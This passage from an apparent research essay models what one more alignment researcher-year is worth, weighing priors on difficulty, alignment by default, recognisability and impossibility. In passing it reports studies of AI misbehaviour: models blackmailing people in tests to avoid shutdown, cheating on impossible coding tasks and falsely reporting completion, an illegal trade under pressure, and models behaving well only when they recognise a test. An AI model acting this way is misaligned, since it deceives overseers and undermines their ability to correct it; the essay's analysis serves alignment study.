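For alignment, x has to be compared with total effort at the deadline. Total effort today is 10,000 researcher-years, so if alignment needs at least 20,000 and the deadline is today, one more year adds nothing to the chance of success. If the deadline is five years away and the field grows at 20% a year, total effort reaches about 25,000, and one more year adds a 0.64 in 100,000 chance. A large programme could also reach the minimum without that growth. Adding 15,000 researcher-years to today's total would give a 3.6% chance of success, even though the first 10,000 of them would achieve nothing alone.

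### An upper bound close to total effort

After recognised failure, the formula is 1/(z ln(y/z)), which becomes very sensitive to y as y approaches z. With z at 10,000 researcher-years and y at 20,000, the marginal chance is about 1.4 in 10,000, ten times the figure for the running example. With y at 11,000, it is about 1 in 950. This bound assumes that a solution will certainly take at most another 1,000 researcher-years, so the whole probability of success is spread over those years and each gets about a thousandth.

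An analyst might set the upper bound for alignment at about 20,000 by using a figure for steam-engine safety as the maximum, though few people would defend that bound. If a solution is worth $1 trillion, the analyst would then value a researcher-year at $144 million.

Failure after 10,000 researcher-years is itself a reason to distrust such a number. Initial bounds of 1,000 and 20,000 imply a 77% chance of success by that point, and an upper bound y of 11,000 raises the chance to 96%. Someone who saw such a likely success fail to happen would reasonably suspect that the upper bound was too low. The formula doesn't allow for this possibility, because it treats y as certain and puts all the remaining probability between the work already done and y. Averaging over several possible upper bounds avoids the problem.

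### A narrow prior

The range of 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years shows both kinds of failure. It covers a single doubling, so w is only 0.69, compared with 9.21 in the running example. A researcher-year inside the range is therefore worth 13 times as much as in the running example, while one outside it is worth nothing.

| Time until people need a solution, at 20% growth | Total effort z | Marginal chance per 100,000, bounds 1,000 and 10 million | Marginal chance per 100,000, bounds 50,000 and 100,000 |
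|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 5 years | 25,000 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 10 years | 62,000 | 0.18 | 2.33 |
| 20 years | 383,000 | 0.028 | 0 |

With the wide range, the value of a researcher declines steadily as the deadline gets later. With the narrow range, the value is zero if the deadline is within five years, because the field is certain to fail. It jumps at ten years, then returns to zero at twenty, because by then the field is certain to have succeeded. Someone using the narrow range would therefore advise a young researcher to join or stay away based almost entirely on a guess about timelines. The narrow range itself rests on a gut feeling about how much of the work is done, which is too weak a basis for that advice.

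### How much a very unsure person can claim

The 30% test for real ignorance that Cotton-Barratt proposed also limits how high the estimate can go. In a box, each factor of ten holds ln(10)/w of the belief. For this to be at most 0.30, w must be at least 7.68, and so

marginal chance ≤ 0.13 / z

At z = 10,000 the ceiling is 1.30 in 100,000, or $13 million per researcher-year if a solution is worth $1 trillion. The running example, at 1.09 in 100,000, is 83% of that ceiling. Anyone who wants a much higher figure has to argue for a smaller z or a more valuable solution, or claim to know something about how hard alignment is. At a total of 62,000, the narrow prior gives 2.33 in 100,000, which is eleven times the ceiling for that total.

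The ceiling is proportional to the probability allowed in one factor of ten. Raising that probability from 30% to 50% raises the ceiling to 0.22/z, and reducing it to 20% lowers the ceiling to 0.09/z.

Cotton-Barratt applies the test to beliefs from before the work began, so the estimate in the running example can reach 1.45 after recognised failure without violating it. But someone who started with the example's range would not pass the test today. Failure has ruled out one of the range's four factors of ten, leaving a third of the probability in each of the other three. If they claim to be as ignorant as they were at the start, they must raise the upper bound to at least 21.5 million, which lowers the estimate back to 1.30.

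The test sets no minimum for the marginal chance, since it puts no upper limit on the width of the box. The discussion under the post on tractability offers a rough minimum. One participant imagines a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it. Even if the problem looks really hard, the participant thinks the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably more than 1%, since the student may find a trick. One reply says that less than 1% is not unreasonable if the student has tried every available tool and cannot learn new ones. A separate comment is undecided between the two views, but says that getting stuck is less plausible when a whole academic subfield is working on the problem, as in alignment.

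A 1% chance per doubling gives a marginal chance of 0.014/z, and Cotton-Barratt's ceiling corresponds to 9% per doubling. With these as limits, the marginal chance at z = 10,000 is between 0.14 and 1.30 in 100,000. A tenfold error in z would change the estimate slightly more than moving across this ninefold range. However, the lower limit is only an intuition about students, and it does not cover someone with a specific reason to think that no solution is near.

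### Expected difficulty responds differently

"How much work will alignment take?" sounds like nearly the same question as "What is one more researcher worth?", but the answers behave very differently when the upper bound moves. The average difficulty under a log-uniform prior is

expected difficulty = (y − x) / w

In the running example, this is about 1.09 million researcher-years. As with the marginal chance, the width is in the denominator, but here y is in the numerator, outside any logarithm.

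| | y = 10 million | y = 1 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal chance per 100,000, prior | 1.09 | 0.72 | falls by a third |
| Midpoint of the box (researcher-years) | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 times higher |
| Expected difficulty (researcher-years) | 1.09 million | 72.4 million | 67 times higher |

In the running example, the top of the range, from 1 million to 10 million, has only a quarter of the probability but contributes 90% of the average difficulty. The average is therefore a poor description of what will probably happen, because there is a 76% chance that alignment needs less work than the average.

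The upper bound, y, matters much less to somebody deciding whether to become a researcher than to a government asking whether it could afford to solve alignment. With a total of 10,000 researcher-years, alignment goes unsolved whether it needs 5 million or 500 million. Moving belief from 5 million to 500 million therefore greatly raises the expected difficulty but doesn't change the value of the next researcher-year. Raising y lowers that value only because the distribution is assumed to stay flat, so some belief has to move from the region around z to the newly included difficulties.

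Confusing the two questions produces large errors. An analyst might reason that if the job takes 1.09 million researcher-years, each one contributes an equal share, or 0.09 in 100,000. That estimate is twelve times too low for the running example, and more than 500 times too low when y is 1 billion. Equal shares make sense for what the post on tractability calls problems with a linear structure, such as clearing a huge pile of trash from a backyard, where every load removed leaves less trash. In the threshold model, nothing improves until total effort reaches D, so the value of a researcher-year depends on how likely D is to lie just above z, regardless of how much work the harder cases would need.

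## Weight on alignment being solved by default

Raising the upper bound of the assumed difficulty range a hundredfold lowers the estimated value of a researcher-year by only a third. Expecting alignment to work out without special effort can lower the estimate much further, because it moves probability outside that range.

The default weight, a, is the probability that alignment needs no effort beyond what AI developers make anyway. As long as the rest of the prior keeps its shape and total effort stays the same, the marginal chance becomes

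(1 − a) / (zw)

and any weight on alignment being impossible shrinks it in the same way. The table applies this to the running example, with a solution worth $1 trillion.

| Default weight a | Chance of success by z | Marginal chance per 100,000 | Value of a researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.09 | $10.9 million |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.54 | $5.4 million |
| 90% | 92.5% | 0.11 | $1.1 million |
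| 99% | 99.25% | 0.011 | $110,000 |

Raising the weight on alignment being solved by default from 10% to 20% lowers the estimate of a researcher's value by a ninth. Raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the estimate tenfold, as much as widening the assumed range of difficulty to 40 factors of ten would. People who think alignment is mostly fine seldom distinguish carefully between 90% and 99%, so they would do better to estimate directly whether the chance that it isn't solved by default is one in ten or one in a hundred.

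### What developers would do anyway

Developers have commercial reasons to do some safety work, since a model that lies to customers or cheats on their coding tasks is a worse product. The line between that work and alignment research is unclear. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes a borderline case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Most of the heavily trained models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic created extra training data and prompts to address such behaviour, with one person doing most of the work, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate was essentially zero. A company that cared only about sales might well have done the same.

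Suppose developers would have done 4,000 of the running example's 10,000 researcher-years anyway. The box starts at 1,000, so it already includes the cases where 4,000 is enough, and they hold 15% of its probability. An analyst can leave them there, or call them default weight and start the box at 4,000:

0.85 / (10,000 × ln(10,000,000/4,000)) = 1.09 in 100,000

The estimate is the same as before because only the labels have changed. If the analyst adds the 15% to the default weight but forgets to move the lower bound, those cases count twice and the estimate falls to 0.92. Removing the 4,000 from z without changing the bounds is a worse mistake. It raises the estimate to 1.81 and again measures z and the bounds in different units. It is simplest to count commercial work in z and keep default weight for cases where alignment needs no deliberate safety work.

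Developers may also do more alignment work by default as it becomes easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, each assigned to reduce a single known failure, such as deception or flattery. Each trained the target model for about 30 minutes at a time on one chip. Across ten failures, their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Few developers would skip a fix that takes so little time and compute. But the team chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure, so the result is only weak evidence of how much work hidden failures need.

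Commercial pressure may not fix alignment problems that customers never see. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) expects labs that cannot align their models to find superficial fixes that appear to work but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations, because too much money depends on releasing the models. If he is right, a year of commercial safety work is worth less than a year spent looking for these hidden problems. Counting only half of the 4,000 commercial years would reduce z to 8,000 and raise the marginal chance to 1.36 in 100,000.

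### Who expects alignment by default

Older estimates of the chance of alignment by default range from about 10% to about 90%, partly because people meant different things by the term. *Alignment By Default* gave the low figure. It described a world where researchers keep adding data and computing power and using whatever seems to work, which is close to the strict definition used here.

The high figure came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, in one of four interviews from 2019 that he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without additional intervention by longtermists, people who prioritise humanity's long-run future. However, his "default" still included plenty of work. He expected problems to show up early and ordinary machine-learning researchers to fix them, because nobody wants to build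 unaligned AI. If z includes all those researchers, much of the 90% belongs in the box. His estimate also assumed gradual progress, and he put the chance of doom at 70% if AI capabilities jumped suddenly.

Paul Christiano estimated in the same series that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this loss to 5%. He thought things might go well if there turned out to be no problem, if a little effort was enough, or if people agreed not to build dangerous systems. Only the first clearly counts as alignment being solved by default, and the last doesn't involve solving alignment.

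By Christiano's numbers, a field can also be worth having when the default weight is high. If a is 90%, halving the remaining 10% means covering half the box, which takes 100,000 researcher-years in the running example. That effort would raise the probability of a solution by five percentage points, which is worth $50 billion if a solution is worth $1 trillion.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025, makes the fullest recent argument for putting a high weight on alignment being solved by default. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* he argues that language models learn what people consider good and bad from the text they are first trained on, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

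In one experiment he cites, a model playing a stock trader made an illegal trade after its managers pressured it. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the model was trying to guess what its managers wanted. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He also points out that models are still too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, yet nobody has caught one scheming to take over the world.

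Garriga-Alonso says he is not fully convinced, and thinks people should still do "all the obvious things" for alignment. Some of his evidence, such as the lie-detector experiment, is alignment research that worked. That evidence supports a low but nonzero D at least as well as it supports D = 0, and strictly speaking, only D = 0 counts as alignment being solved by default.

The same goes for Leike, who wrote that he had never been so optimistic about alignment. His main evidence is automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models did much better on these audits in November 2025 than in May, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. He also thinks people can avoid aligning a superintelligence directly by building an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. But he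 says current work is "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, and that his team made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers. Leike describes a problem that looks solvable with work, so his optimism mostly moves belief towards the lower end of the box.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, came closer to stating a default weight. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. This still isn't quite a default weight, because today's techniques already contain thousands of researcher-years of work. The distinction doesn't affect the value of the next researcher, since an extra year of work adds nothing if the existing work is enough.

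If 5–8% of the probability lies above today's total of 10,000, spread evenly on a log scale up to 10 million, the marginal chance is between 0.07 and 0.12 in 100,000. That is roughly a tenth of the figure with no weight on alignment being solved by default. It is probably too low to represent Dalrymple's view, since people could lose control of AI without going extinct.

### What good behaviour so far can prove

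Evan Hubinger thinks the field has mostly not encountered the hard parts of alignment yet, and he doesn't take the good behaviour of current models as much evidence about those parts. He points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions. He expects more capable models to hide such intentions better.

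Early in 2024, Hubinger gave three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong. He put 5–10% on the initial training on text producing a misaligned model, and has since reduced this to 1–5%. He put 10–15% on later training accidentally selecting a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate. He gave the highest probability, 20–25%, to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which rewards gaining resources and power. Developers had done little of this last kind of training when he wrote, so he thought its danger was almost untested.

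With the revised first figure, the three figures add up to 31–45%. The other 55–69% can't be treated as his default weight, because the figures leave out the problem of supervising systems smarter than people and come with no stated assumption about how much safety work is done. Even a default weight that high would leave the marginal chance at 0.34 to 0.49 in 100,000, several times the figure based on Dalrymple's estimate.

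Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso disagree mainly about what alignment failures should look like before AI is superhuman. Suppose somebody starts with a 50% weight on alignment being solved by default, and thinks that models would certainly have behaved well so far if alignment were easy. If models had only a 50% chance of behaving this well if alignment were hard, seeing good behaviour raises the default weight to 67% and lowers the value of a researcher by a third. If that chance was 90%, the default weight rises only to 53%. Garriga-Alonso's evidence is strong against theories that predicted visible scheming by now, but weak against Hubinger's, which predicts that trouble arrives later.

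### Low risk is not the same as high default weight

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks people could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer. That figure depends on international coordination and heavy investment in safety, so the remaining 93% is not the weight he puts on alignment being solved by default. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try", and anyone who agrees should put a high value on the people trying to reduce it.

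In the running example, two people both expect a 7.5% chance of failure after 10,000 researcher-years, but their estimates of a researcher's value can still be far apart.

| | Default weight | Bounds of the box | Chance of failure by z | Marginal chance per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects alignment by default | 90% | 1,000 to 10 million | 7.5% | 0.11 |
| Expects the field to succeed | 0% | 1,000 to about 12,050 | 7.5% | 4.02 |

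The second person values the next researcher-year 37 times as highly as the first. Few people would defend an upper bound as low as 12,050, but the example shows that a risk estimate can't be used here unless its author states how much work it assumes. A survey could ask how likely alignment is to succeed if all alignment work stopped today except developers' ordinary product work. The answers would still include the benefit of past research, which is fine for valuing the next researcher.

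### Whether anyone would know

If people could always recognise a solution, a high weight on alignment being solved by default would not last long. If they saw that a system was aligned, they would stop working on the problem. If they reached the deadline without a solution, they would know that alignment was not easy.

Let r be the chance that people would recognise a solution if they had one, and let s be the prior probability that they already have one, either by default or through the work done so far. If the deadline is today and nobody has recognised a solution, the marginal chance is

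[(1 − a) / (zw)] ÷ (1 − rs)

In the running example, s is a + 0.25(1 − a), because the first 10,000 researcher-years cover a quarter of the box. The table gives the marginal chance per 100,000.

| Default weight before updating | r = 0% | r = 50% | r = 90% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.79 | 1.24 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| 99% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 1.45 |

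With perfect recognition, everyone's estimate ends up at 1.45, however confident they were that alignment would be easy. If recognition is impossible, the lack of an announced solution is no evidence, so default weight keeps its full effect. Even at r = 90%, someone who started with a default weight of 99% ends up with an estimate less than a tenth of 1.45. An analyst who uses the formula for recognised failure therefore removes default weight by assumption.

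There are good reasons to think r is well below 100% for alignment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. At every step, researchers must estimate the probability that the new system is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden goal. Because they cannot test this by putting a dangerous system in a position to cause serious harm, they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the real system.

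Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguish two ways this plan could fail even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. People might find no solution and know it, or they might find a convincing safety argument that is wrong. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, as they did with the aether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In alignment, people might discover the error only by deploying a misaligned system.

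Adding up evidence that is less independent than it looks can produce a misleading argument. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the odds that the system is scheming start out even, and each paper alone would halve them. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If the shared theory means that all ten provide only as much evidence as one, the chance is still 33%, although every paper may be correct given its assumptions.

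Using AIs as researchers may make this worse, because training them on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. People can catch this behavior because they know the tasks are impossible, but they have no comparable way to check whether a superintelligence is aligned.

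A false safety argument makes an unsafe system look safe. The opposite error, failing to recognise a system that really is aligned, protects the weight on alignment being solved by default. Both errors have the same cause. If safe and unsafe systems would produce similar evidence, a careful person cannot be confident about either.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way the current models were trained, and tests of the models themselves. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments being reasonably independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model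 behaves well because it knows it is being watched, both the tests and the reassuring experience with earlier models could be misleading.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report, so a deeper one might have found better evidence. But if today's models were aligned, the field would probably look much as it does now, with well-behaved models, incomplete safety arguments and researchers still at work.

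### The value of showing that a system is safe

Even when alignment is easy, showing that a system is safe is useful if it leads developers to release a system they would otherwise have held back, because the world then gets the benefits sooner. It makes no difference if they would have released the system anyway.

Suppose that without a demonstration there is a 20% chance that developers hold back a safe system, and that the delay costs $50 billion. Suppose also that finding a convincing demonstration is a problem of unknown difficulty with the same box as alignment. The value of a researcher-year is then

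[(1 − a) × $1 trillion + a × 20% × $50 billion] / (zw)

At a default weight of 90%, the second term raises the value from $1.09 million to $1.18 million. At 99%, it nearly doubles the value, from about $109,000 to $216,000. Even somebody certain that alignment will happen by default would value the year at $109,000 instead of nothing. These inputs are invented, but the second term would be much larger only if delay were very expensive or developers were very cautious. Halberstadt calls it naive to think that labs will slow down if they cannot align their models.

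Showing that alignment is solved by default would also free researchers to work on something else. Cotton-Barratt's 2014 model included this kind of saving by counting the resources no longer needed once a problem is solved. He thought it would rarely change the value of worthwhile research by more than a factor of two. The saving is even smaller relative to a $1 trillion solution, unless the solved-by-default case has so much weight that almost nothing else is left in the estimate.

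The demonstration must also be one that an unsafe system would probably fail. Otherwise, it gives developers no reason to release a safe system and withhold an unsafe one. Much of the benefit of a good test therefore comes from the hard cases, where it stops people from deploying a dangerous system. An analyst who credits that benefit to the easy cases will overestimate the value of research in those cases.

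## Weight on alignment being impossible or beyond any plausible field

A 20% chance that alignment is impossible lowers the value of the next researcher-year by a fifth, and so does a 20% chance that alignment works out by default. Once people know the field has failed, they can rule out the cases where alignment needed no special work, but not those where it is impossible, since the field would have failed in those too. The impossible cases should therefore get more weight the longer the field fails.

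### What people mean by impossible

People use "impossible" for at least three claims about alignment. The strictest is that no aligned superintelligence can exist, and that somebody could in principle prove this mathematically. A weaker claim is that aligned superintelligences could exist but people have no workable way to build one. The weakest of the three is that a method exists but takes, say, 50 million researcher-years, more work than any field will ever do.

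More work can help only if alignment has a difficulty D that enough effort could reach. Cases where D exists but is beyond any plausible field get the beyond-field weight, b, and cases with no such D get the impossible weight, i. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* doesn't separate impossibility in principle from impossibility in practice at the top of its scale, where alignment is "probably impossible in practice, if not in principle". This doesn't affect a researcher's value, since an extra year of work is worth nothing in either case.

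The claim that alignment is impossible in practice is the hardest to place on a scale of difficulty. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people could probably align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But even three hundred years of theory, it argues, would probably produce a wrong answer if nobody could watch an AI become radically smarter a few times and learn from the result. Scholars long agreed that the Sun went around the Earth and gave this up only after Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter, whereas a comparable error about alignment would kill everyone before they could learn from it.

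On this view, researchers lack a test of alignment that is safe to fail, and no number of researcher-years can make up for that. These cases belong in i unless somebody invents such a test, which would give alignment a finite D and move them into the box. An analyst who gives a figure for i should therefore say what conditions they are assuming.

*How hard a problem is alignment* considers a different argument for practical impossibility. If controlling a superintelligence means out-thinking it, people can't do it without help from an aligned superintelligence, which they don't have. The author doubts that control has to work this way. He understands how hormones such as oxytocin attach him to his wife and child, and he suspects he could have resisted them, but he never wanted to. A simple motive might likewise hold a much smarter mind that fully understood it. This seems a good reply to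 the claim that nothing could work, but a weaker one to the worry about testing, and the author himself sees a "vast and dangerous gap" between having this idea and safely confirming it.

### The case against a general solution

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* against treating alignment as a problem that can be solved once and for all. The paper claims that alignment has no clear definition, that it cannot be solved where it is defined, and that even where it could be solved, the solution would not make society safe.

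Großmann argues that the definition fails because human values conflict, change over time and may change in response to AI. If years of living with AI systems made people more willing to let them act independently, the systems would have altered the standard by which people judge them. This is a strong objection to any plan to permanently align AI with "human values". It matters much less for avoiding takeover, because even people whose values conflict don't want an AI to kill or overpower them. *How hard a problem is alignment* adds that any capable AI would understand this wish, so the danger of extinction comes from an AI that doesn't care about it.

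Großmann argues that alignment is unsolvable even with a fixed target, citing results about checking, monitoring and training. Checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known general method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Monitors miss some harmful behaviour, and training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. Großmann concludes that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, but grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified goals in restricted settings. Großmann also grants that the computational results describe worst cases. "Not solvable" here means that no general guarantee is available. A system could still behave well for as long as people used it, without proof that it would.

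Großmann's point about rare failures bears more directly on takeover. If a system fails once in a million uses, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%, and one may be enough for a takeover. So an approximately aligned system may not be good enough. But cutting the failure rate to one in 100 million would reduce that 63% to 1%. This might take an enormous amount of work, perhaps more than any field could supply, which is a reason to raise D. Rare failures would be a reason to raise i only if no amount of work could get the failure rate below some level. Großmann mentions pressures that might keep the rate up, such as competition that favours less cautious systems, but does not show that they set such a limit.

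The last part of the argument is that solving alignment for each AI system is worth less than people assume if aligned systems can do harm together. Großmann cites an experiment in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical principles less well. If a solution delivered only half of the $1 trillion in the running example, a researcher-year would be worth $5.4 million instead of $10.9 million, but its chance of making the difference would still be 1.09 in 100,000. An analyst who raises i to account for this concern and also reduces the value of a solution counts the concern twice.

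Großmann's argument could justify a weight on impossibility (i) close to 100% if alignment means a permanent guarantee that AI will follow human values. If alignment means avoiding takeover, most of the argument supports a higher difficulty or a less valuable solution rather than a higher i.

### What an undecidability proof rules out

A mathematical proof seems a better reason for putting weight on alignment being impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that no program can decide, for every possible AI, whether its behaviour will always be acceptable. They apply Rice's theorem, which covers any yes-or-no question about what programs do if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

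The informal proof starts by assuming a verifier that can read any AI's code and always judge correctly whether the AI will behave well. Someone could then build an AI that runs a copy of the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This AI would misbehave if the verifier passed it and behave well if the verifier rejected it. The verifier would be wrong in both cases, so no verifier can always be right.

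The proof depends on the verifier having to handle every program, including one designed to defeat it. Developers don't face that task, because they choose what to build. Melo and colleagues point out that developers could start with components that provably behave acceptably and combine them only in ways that preserve this, which yields infinitely many systems with the same guarantee. Developers could also add a filter to any AI that always finishes its computation, replacing each unacceptable output with a safe default. The filter needs a computable definition of "acceptable", which would be very hard to write, but the proof doesn't show that writing one is impossible.

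The theorem does not apply to a network with fixed-length inputs, since somebody could in principle try every input. Doing so is infeasible in practice, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that restricting AI to finite machines helps only while the machine stays the same. No algorithm can tell, for every safe system that rewrites its own code, whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. Adding a second AI to check the first doesn't help, because a checker able to audit a fully general AI would itself be fully general and need its own checker.

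This limit is more serious for superintelligence, since many people expect AI systems to design their successors. But it only limits certification, and a particular system might stay safe through every rewrite even if nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Developers could also forbid rewrites, or check each new version before running it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can sometimes certify one fixed system at one moment, though the check may take impractically long. He argues that each such restriction gives up some generality, speed or certainty.

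*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that, under general conditions, an impossibility result about perfect safety also applies to safety with a small permitted error, so the result can't be dismissed on the grounds that nobody needs perfect safety. Even if that is right, the new result is limited to the same subject as the old one. A theorem that rules out universal checkers would also rule out universal checkers that are allowed a few mistakes, but aligned systems would still be possible.

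These proofs lower r, the chance that people would recognise a solution, more than they raise i. If nobody can certify that a superintelligence is aligned, researchers could solve alignment without knowing it.

### Updating on failure

Cotton-Barratt argues in the comments on the Global Priorities Project crosspost that the value of work is proportional to the chance that the problem is solvable. With i at 20%, the marginal chance in the running example is 0.8 × 1.09, or 0.87, in 100,000, and a researcher-year is worth $8.7 million.

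The probability and the figure it multiplies have to come from the same point in time. Someone who says today, after 10,000 failed researcher-years, that alignment has a 20% chance of being impossible has already taken the failure into account. If they would have recognised success, they should multiply 0.8 by the figure after recognised failure, 1.45, which gives 1.16. Someone who held the 20% before any work began still has to update it. The new impossible weight is

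i / [1 − (1 − i) × s]

where s is the chance that the work so far would have solved a solvable problem. In the running example s is 25% at 10,000 researcher-years, so the impossible weight rises to 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

| Effort known to have failed (researcher-years) | Impossible weight | Marginal chance per 100,000 | Same, if alignment were certainly solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 8.69 | 10.9 |
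| 10,000 | 25% | 1.09 | 1.45 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 0.145 | 0.217 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.0217 | 0.0434 |

Alignment researchers have worked for about 25 years without solving the problem. How much this should raise the probability that alignment is impossible depends on how much of the plausible range of difficulty the work has covered, and the first 10,000 researcher-years cover only a quarter of it. A commenter on the crosspost imagined an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25% chance of being possible and would lower that to below 10% after a set period of failed work. That drop is justified only if the period is long enough to solve more than two-thirds of the solvable cases. Alignment work reaches two-thirds of the range at about 464,000 researcher-years.

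*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through a smaller problem with the same structure. A letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. After four drawers have been searched and found empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

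In the running example, each drawer is a part of the box over which total effort slightly more than triples. Four empty drawers correspond to 100,000 failed researcher-years, and the chance that alignment is solvable is again 67%. The next drawer is more likely to hold the solution than the last one was, but searching it takes more than three times as much work, so each researcher-year adds less than before.

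The update is smaller if people might fail to recognise a solution. If they have only a 50% chance of noticing one, 10,000 researcher-years without a recognised success raise the weight on impossibility from 20% to 22%. If they could never notice one, the weight would stay at 20%.

Even a small weight on alignment being impossible can greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected alignment by default. With perfect recognition and no impossible weight, that person's estimate of the marginal chance after 10,000 failed researcher-years would be 1.45 in 100,000. If they instead start with 90% on alignment by default, 5% on impossible and 5% on the box, failure eliminates the 90% and a quarter of the box's weight. The impossible weight then rises from 5% to 57%, and the marginal chance is only 0.62 in 100,000.

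Continuing to work on alignment can still make sense as the weight on impossibility rises. In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, the best plan is to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. But their researcher has unlimited time, whereas alignment has a deadline. In the running example, after 1,000,000 failed researcher-years, the next one would be worth about $217,000, which might not cover the cost of employing the researcher.

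### Where the weight comes from

Multiplying by 1 − i assumes that the weight i on impossibility comes evenly from the whole range of difficulty. But someone who becomes more pessimistic may shift weight only from the hard end, which doesn't change the value of the next researcher-year because the field wasn't going to reach those cases.

| Where a 20% impossible weight comes from | Marginal chance per 100,000 at z = 10,000 |
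|---|---|
| Evenly from the whole box | 0.87 |
| Only from difficulties above 1,000,000 | 1.09 |
| Only from difficulties between about 3,200 and 32,000 | 0.22 |

All three people in the table give alignment a 20% chance of being impossible, yet their estimates of a researcher's value differ by a factor of five because they assign different probabilities to difficulties just above z. A hiring decision therefore depends on the chance that 11,000 researcher-years would be enough, not on whether alignment needs 5 million or is impossible.

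Raising the upper bound also reduces the probability assigned to the region just above z. Raising y from 10 million to 1 billion puts a third of the probability above the old bound and lowers the marginal chance to 0.72. Keeping y at 10 million and treating a third of cases as impossible gives the same number. Both approaches also give 0.87 after recognised failure.

| Impossible weight, with y at 10 million | Upper bound y that gives the same estimate with no impossible weight |
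|---|---|
| 20% | 100 million |
| 33% | 1 billion |
| 50% | 100 billion |
| 80% | 10²³ |

Mild pessimism can be expressed either by raising the upper bound on difficulty or by putting a separate weight on alignment being impossible. At a 50% weight, the equivalent upper bound is already as much work as everyone now alive could do in about twelve years. Someone more pessimistic than that should state the weight directly, because no upper bound they could defend would express their view.

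### Choosing a ceiling for the field

Deciding how much weight to put on alignment being beyond any plausible field requires an estimate of the most work a field could do. Apollo is the obvious candidate because people have supplied that much effort before, about 3.5 million person-years including the earlier rocketry. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts Apollo's cost at roughly $200 billion in today's money and calls that entirely affordable.

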